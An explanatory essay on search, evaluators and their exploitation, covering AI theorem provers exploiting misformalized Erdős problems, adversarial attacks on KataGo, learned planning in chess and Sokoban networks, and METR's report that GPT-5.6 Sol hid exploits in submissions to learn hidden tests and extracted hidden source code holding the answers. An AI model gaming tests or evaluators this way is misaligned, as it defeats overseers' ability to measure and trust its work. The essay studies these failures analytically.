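The mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of an open problem, Erdős problem 480, by exploiting an error in the problem's formal statement.

In November 2025, Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124 raised the question of which problem Erdős had meant to ask, which a proof checker cannot settle. In Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, Thomas Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct. But Erdős had asked two versions of the problem, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version both times and misstated it in 1997.

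A single ambiguous word can have the same effect. Problem 741 concerns the "density" of sets of numbers, which has several definitions. Adamczewski and Bloom recount that an AI agent disproved part of the problem under one definition and proved it under another, and that this part remains open under a third.

*Formal Conjectures* reports that its contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations. They regularly run automated provers on the whole collection, and inspecting the results "primarily reveals misformalizations". Wrong statements can make up most of the results even when they are rare in the collection, because they tend to be easier to settle. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 1,000 formal statements are wrong, and that a prover can settle half of those but only 1% of the correct ones. It then settles 20 wrong statements and about 10 correct ones, so about two thirds of its results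 don't settle the intended problems.

The maintainers treat an unexpectedly easy proof or disproof as a reason to re-examine the statement. They also have people review each contribution, and encourage contributors to prove simple facts about new definitions to check that they behave as intended.

### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A day later OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others.

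A Lean check would normally catch a sign error in a proof. If a result has no Lean version, readers have to find such errors themselves, and OpenAI warns that some may remain. For results with Lean versions, readers still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

This comparison is easier when someone else wrote the formal statement beforehand. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Its Lean proof used the statement from *Formal Conjectures*, with only technical changes such as notation, so OpenAI could not have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Readers also need to know which version of the problem the statement covers, because the official prize problem lists four alternatives. OpenAI claimed two of them, both for fluids subject to an outside force.

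A Lean proof is also no evidence that a result is new or important. In a February discussion on Lean Zulip (2026), a contributor considered a set of AI-written solutions, of which 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. The contributor argued that formalizing them could help separate the two groups but would not help much in deciding whether the correct ones had proved anything interesting.

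### Lucky flaws and generators that target the score

An exploit can arise when a generator happens to produce a flawed answer that scores well, and the search keeps it. It can also arise when the generator infers how the scoring works and writes answers to take advantage of it.

By the np bound, drawing fewer answers protects against flaws that occur rarely and by chance, but it protects much less against a generator that optimizes for the score. If the generator attempts an exploit in 30% of its answers, and an exploit always gets the top score, even best-of-10 returns an exploit 97% of the time. Fixing one loophole may not help much, because the generator can search for another.

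An evolutionary search lies between these cases. A chance exploit needs to appear only once, because the wrapper then gives the winning program to the language model as an example for later ones. The reports on the AI CUDA Engineer and AlphaEvolve do not establish whether the first exploits were accidents. Developers could investigate this by counting exploits in answers the model writes before any selection and without seeing earlier scores.

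METR (2026) provides clearer evidence of the second kind from its June tests of GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent on software tasks. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. These methods are too specific to be lucky mistakes. The first also shows that hidden tests, which nearly eliminated exploits in ImpossibleBench, may not stay hidden if the model's code runs where it can reach them.

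METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
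| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Counting the cheating attempts as failures may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent program, but it believes that prompts and task instructions also affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

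These exploits did not depend on a search program choosing among finished answers, but adding best-of-n with the same scoring would make them more likely to be selected.

### What case reports leave out

Case reports cannot establish how often searches exploit their evaluators. Sakana AI's update mentions "a number of cases" but not what share of the kernels they made up, and Georgiev and colleagues do not say how many runs exploited the evaluator. Adamczewski and Bloom similarly complain that companies announce AI solutions to mathematics problems without disclosing all their failed attempts. Their own benchmark avoids this by fixing the problems in advance and reporting every result. To measure the frequency of exploits in the same way, developers would have to save every winning answer and inspect a random sample.

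Exploits that nobody noticed are also missing. People found the cases above because something looked wrong, such as an impossible score, a speed-up that outsiders could not reproduce or a trivial proof of an open problem. A kernel that became 20% faster by skipping part of a calculation might never be noticed.

Comparing two independent reviews can give a rough estimate of how many exploits both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 exploits in a set of winning programs, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's exploits, so 15 is probably about half of the total, which would be about 30. Together the reviewers found 25, so they missed about 5. If some exploits are hard for everyone to spot, the true number is higher.

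## Evidence from game-playing networks on search inside and outside the weights

A strong Go or chess program can choose a move from a single pass of its network, or from a tree search that explores possible continuations and uses the network to judge them. Researchers can therefore vary the amount of search while keeping the network fixed. They also don't need a gold model, because the rules determine who won. Some networks play well with no search program around them, and researchers have looked inside these networks for search learned in training.

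### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its network has a policy output, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value output, which estimates the chance of winning. A Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs. The search budget is the number of visits, or steps of tree exploration, before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

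Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversarial program to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random weights, so the researchers raised the difficulty in stages, first by using later versions of KataGo and then by giving KataGo more visits, meaning more search per move.

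The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Just before losing, KataGo's value output typically put its chance of winning above 99.5%. Searching with just 32 visits was enough to stop the adversary from exploiting KataGo.

The researchers then blocked early passing and trained a new adversary, which found a more durable weakness. This adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary is otherwise weak enough for beginners to beat. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

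| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the ring attack |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from 50 games each, so their margins of error exceed ten percentage points. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

### Which errors the search corrected

The adversary predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions became less accurate as KataGo's search budget grew. Its win rate could have fallen for this reason, rather than because search corrected the network's judgement, so Wang and colleagues also tested fixed positions. They took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, found the last position in each where it could still have won, and reran the search there with larger budgets. KataGo preferred a winning move in five of the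 ten positions at 50,000 visits and in eight at 500,000.

Those games came from an earlier, weaker adversary. The researchers also took five positions from games that the full adversary had won against KataGo at 1 million visits. Even with 1 billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

A likely reason is that the search can correct the value estimate only if it reaches positions where the danger to the ring is obvious. If the network's estimates are wrong for every position before that, searching more of them only adds more wrong estimates to the average. The full adversary had also trained against larger searches, and its traps were deeper. KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 for the earlier adversary. If a search had to try ten moves at every turn, looking two moves further would require searching 100 times as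 many positions. KataGo's search is more selective than that, but it selects moves partly by the same mistaken estimates.

Deep search doesn't always make an evaluator's errors harmless. A search of 32 visits was enough against the passing trick, but 1 billion visits were not enough in some ring positions. Wang and colleagues accept that unlimited search would never make a mistake, but no computer can come close to that limit in Go.

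More search helped KataGo against the adversary, but it can worsen the results of best-of-n with a learned evaluator. Best-of-n itself selects the answers that the evaluator overrates. In the KataGo games, the adversary's training found the positions that KataGo overrated, and KataGo's own search partly corrected those errors.

### Defences that stopped only known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 KataGo network at 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

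*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each. The table shows how often the ring attack still won when the defended program used 65,536 visits.

| Defence | Games won by the attack |
|---|---|
| KataGo's training on attack positions, continued to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and a defender in turn | 42% |
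| A network with a different architecture, a vision transformer | 78% |

The second defence produced a program that beat all eight earlier attackers from its own training. The new attack used another variation on the ring, which people find about as easy to counter as the old ones. The third defence tested a theory that KataGo is vulnerable because its convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods. It used a transformer, which has no such restriction, and its failure counts against the theory. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the vulnerability comes from training a program only against itself, but they did not test this.

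The defences did make attacks require more computation. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any single known attack also took little computation, and over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training against them. Developers who retrain a reward model on the bad answers that a search found may face the same problem, because the next search can find a variation on those answers.

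### Disagreement between policy and value

An evaluator can be wrong in many positions without losing games. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, studied small networks trained by AlphaZero's method. Apart from a penalty on large weights, this training minimizes

(z − v)² − Σ π(a)·ln p(a)

where z is the result of the game, v is the network's estimate of it, π(a) is the share of visits that the tree search gave to move a, and p(a) is the probability that the network gives to that move. The first term trains the value output and the second trains the policy output. Nothing in the formula requires the two to agree.

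The experiments used tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four because these games are solved, so a program can compute the true value of a position. The tests on ordinary tic-tac-toe covered every legal position. The program played perfectly with search, but its value estimate was close to the opposite of the truth in about 4% of positions. In some positions the policy favoured a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. Errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited.

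To find badly misjudged endgame positions in the larger games, the researchers made the program play the moves its search rated worst. In 100,000 games of each, they collected over 10,000 such positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and over 50,000 in Connect Four.

They measured disagreement as the KL divergence between the program's search-based move probabilities and a second set computed by looking one move ahead with the value output. In the misjudged positions, the divergence averaged 1.41 nats in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 0.98 in Connect Four. Part of this divergence comes from how the second set is computed, not from contradiction between the outputs. Each move is weighted by e^v, and v lies between −1 and 1, so the second set can never strongly favour one move. With one winning move and four losing ones, a perfect value output gives the winning move only 65%. If the policy correctly gives it 100%,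 the divergence is 0.43 nats even though the two outputs agree completely.

Two changes to training, sometimes choosing moves by the value output and adding rotated or mirrored positions, reduced the divergence to 0.33 and 0.43 nats. Average value error in those positions fell by about half.

Strong play is weak evidence of a sound evaluator, because a good policy and search can keep a program out of positions that its evaluator misjudges. Grupen and colleagues suggest that such faults may explain the attacks on Go programs, but they tested only small networks on simple games. Disagreement between a generator and an evaluator could still be a useful warning sign in a wrapper. But checking for it would probably have missed the ring attack, because KataGo lost every game when it played from its policy alone, and its value output was confidently wrong too.

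### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally uses tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its network without the search. The network reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess when it chooses each move in a single pass. It might play this well by recognizing patterns on the current board or by working out some of the moves to come.

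The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not. Each puzzle has a winning first move, a reply by the opponent and a follow-up move. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square, so the researchers could test which squares mattered. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position with a different best move. Then they used a method called activation patching, in which they copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much the output changed.

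The square where the follow-up move would land was unusually important. Copying its numbers in the tenth of 15 layers reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The altered square and the first move's landing square also matter, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, even the most important one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

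The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the follow-up's landing square to that of the first move. They set one of the component's numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the component's other 4,095 numbers to zero had much less effect. Finally, they trained a simple model to predict the follow-up's landing square from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when it used numbers from a network with random weights.

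These interventions are good evidence that the network uses information about a future move in difficult puzzles. They do not show that it compares several lines of play, as a search would have to, and they do not locate an objective. Jenner told Filan in episode 38.3 of AXRP that the effects were often large but inconsistent, and absent in some puzzles. He also described an unpublished trial on a few puzzles with two winning first moves. Disrupting one move left the network's evaluation high, but disrupting both lowered it sharply, as one would expect if the network evaluated both.

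*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports further evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves. The network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly from one position to another. Look-ahead does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails there or works normally but is overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead.

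### Planning in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a small network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no search program and no model of how moves change the board.

They found that certain sets of internal numbers, which they call path channels, hold the network's plans. Each channel stands for a direction and has one number for every square. A high number means that a box on that square will go in that direction. The network builds a plan as follows:

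1. It marks possible first steps near the boxes and targets.
2. Fixed weights extend these paths square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights encode where each move leads, so they form part of a transition model.
3. Obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another can replace it.
4. Where two paths conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

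The researchers tested this account by changing the network. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. In 86% of attempts, changing the box channels made the network switch to a move the researchers had picked. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level when the researchers multiplied its path-extending weights by 1.4. They also found the main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

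This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the chess network because it shows how the weights build and compare plans. It is still incomplete, since 21 of the 96 channels had no clear function. The network also has only 1.28 million parameters, so we can infer little from it about how common learned planning is in large language models.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers exist. In conference slides titled *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they call the network a "concrete example" of one and write that they can identify "sort of a value function". The "sort of" matters because the 2019 definition requires an explicit objective. The numbers in the path channels act like values when they determine which path wins. But they do not reflect the length of a path, even though training deducted 0.1 from the reward for every step. The network tends to take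 shorter paths because they connect to the target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. Part of its preference therefore comes from the timing of the search, not from a stored score. The evidence for planning is strong, but whether the network has an explicit objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

### Comparing the two forms of search

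| | Search wrapper | Search inside a network |
|---|---|---|
| Where the objective is | In the evaluator and the wrapper's selection rule | Spread through weights and activations; researchers have partly located it in the Sokoban network and not in Leela's |
| Reading it | Anyone running the program can read every score, though a learned evaluator's reasons may be obscure | Requires long analysis, with partial results |
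| Replacing it | Developers load another evaluator | Researchers have changed the Sokoban network's plans but have not given it a new goal |
| Switching the search off | Developers draw one answer or set visits to zero | Researchers have to damage the network, which may also remove other abilities |
| Who sets the budget | The developer | The architecture limits each pass, but the network can influence the number of passes |
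| How errors show | As high scores for bad answers, which people can check | As bad actions, usually with no record of the rejected alternatives |

The Sokoban network gets a fixed amount of computation per move, but it can increase its total computation budget for a level by making extra moves. It often walks in circles before it touches a box, and according to the slides, it learned to do this in training to get more computing time. Each extra step reduces the reward by 0.1, but solving a level adds 10, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes a solution a little more likely. Earlier researchers had found that networks of this type solve more levels when they can process the first position several times before moving.

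The advantages of a wrapper apply only to the part of the search that people wrote. A developer can switch off KataGo's tree search, but any look-ahead in its network would remain. Switching off the tree search also makes the passing trick work again.

### Training on the results of search

The two forms become harder to separate when developers train a network on the results of a search. AlphaZero trains its policy output to match the share of search visits that each move received. If a search makes 800 visits and gives 600 to one move, 150 to a second and 50 to a third, the network learns to give these moves probabilities of about 75%, 19% and 6%. The next search starts from the improved policy, and the cycle repeats. Each round puts some of the search's results into the weights, where they remain even if someone later removes the search program.

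The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from the tree searches of an earlier model, so training on search results can produce a network that looks ahead. This suggests that a network can have reason to learn look-ahead even when a program already searches around it. This result doesn't show that the network copied the tree search, because the training data contained the search's results but not its steps. The Sokoban network learned to plan without a search program to imitate.

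AlphaZero's method trains the value output on the results of finished games, which provides an independent check on the evaluator's errors. If the program loses from a position it rated as won, training lowers the estimate. This corrects an error only if the position occurs in training and the opponent exploits the mistake. When a program plays itself, both sides can overrate the same ring of stones. The opponent then doesn't try to capture the ring, and its owner wins, which reinforces the wrong estimate. KataGo's weakness may have survived its training in this way.

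Imitating best-of-n has no such check when a learned evaluator makes the final choice. Suppose a generator learns to reproduce the results of best-of-n exactly. The chance that one of its answers has an original rank of u or less is then uⁿ. If developers apply best-of-n again, that chance becomes

(uⁿ)ⁿ = u^(n²)

so k rounds of training have the same effect as one search with n^k draws from the original generator. Three rounds with only ten draws each are equivalent to best-of-1,000.

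In the earlier example with one worthless, top-scoring answer in 1,000, expected quality is therefore 0.90 after each of the first two rounds and then falls to 0.37. A developer who checked quality only after those two rounds would have no warning of the drop. Real training copies the search imperfectly, and developers may improve the evaluator between rounds, so errors could spread more slowly.

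By this stage, replacing the evaluator no longer removes its errors. Without a wrapper, the generator gives a worthless answer 63% of the time. Most searches could still succeed with a perfect evaluator, since ten draws would include at least one sound answer 99% of the time. But the developer would have to keep running that search or retrain the generator.

A third method trains a language model on the steps of a search as well as its results. In *Guided Stream of Search*, Moon, Park and Song (2024) used Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 in which the target number varies. They wrote out tree searches for 500,000 puzzles as text, including dead ends and returns to earlier steps, and trained a 250-million-parameter model to continue such text. The trained model searches on its own, choosing which branch to try, when to back up and when to stop.

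They then had the model write new searches. When one failed, they inserted a step from a correct solution and let the model continue. Training on the searches that reached the target raised accuracy by 13%, and adding reinforcement learning brought the gain to 20%.

This model falls between the two columns of the table. Training put the search procedure into its weights, but the model writes out the steps as readable text. Changing the target number in the prompt also changes the goal, and the researchers tested the model on targets it had not seen in training. This is a limited form of the goal-swapping that some alignment researchers hoped for, because every goal is still a number to reach by arithmetic.

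A model can also learn the errors that misdirect a search. A successful search may include many poor choices, and a filter that checks only the final answer keeps them all. The model then learns both the detours and the recoveries, although the reward in reinforcement learning also favoured efficient searches. In Countdown, a program can verify the final arithmetic and exclude searches that end in a wrong answer. If a learned evaluator did the filtering instead, it would accept searches that ended in answers it overrated, and the model would learn to search for more answers of that type.
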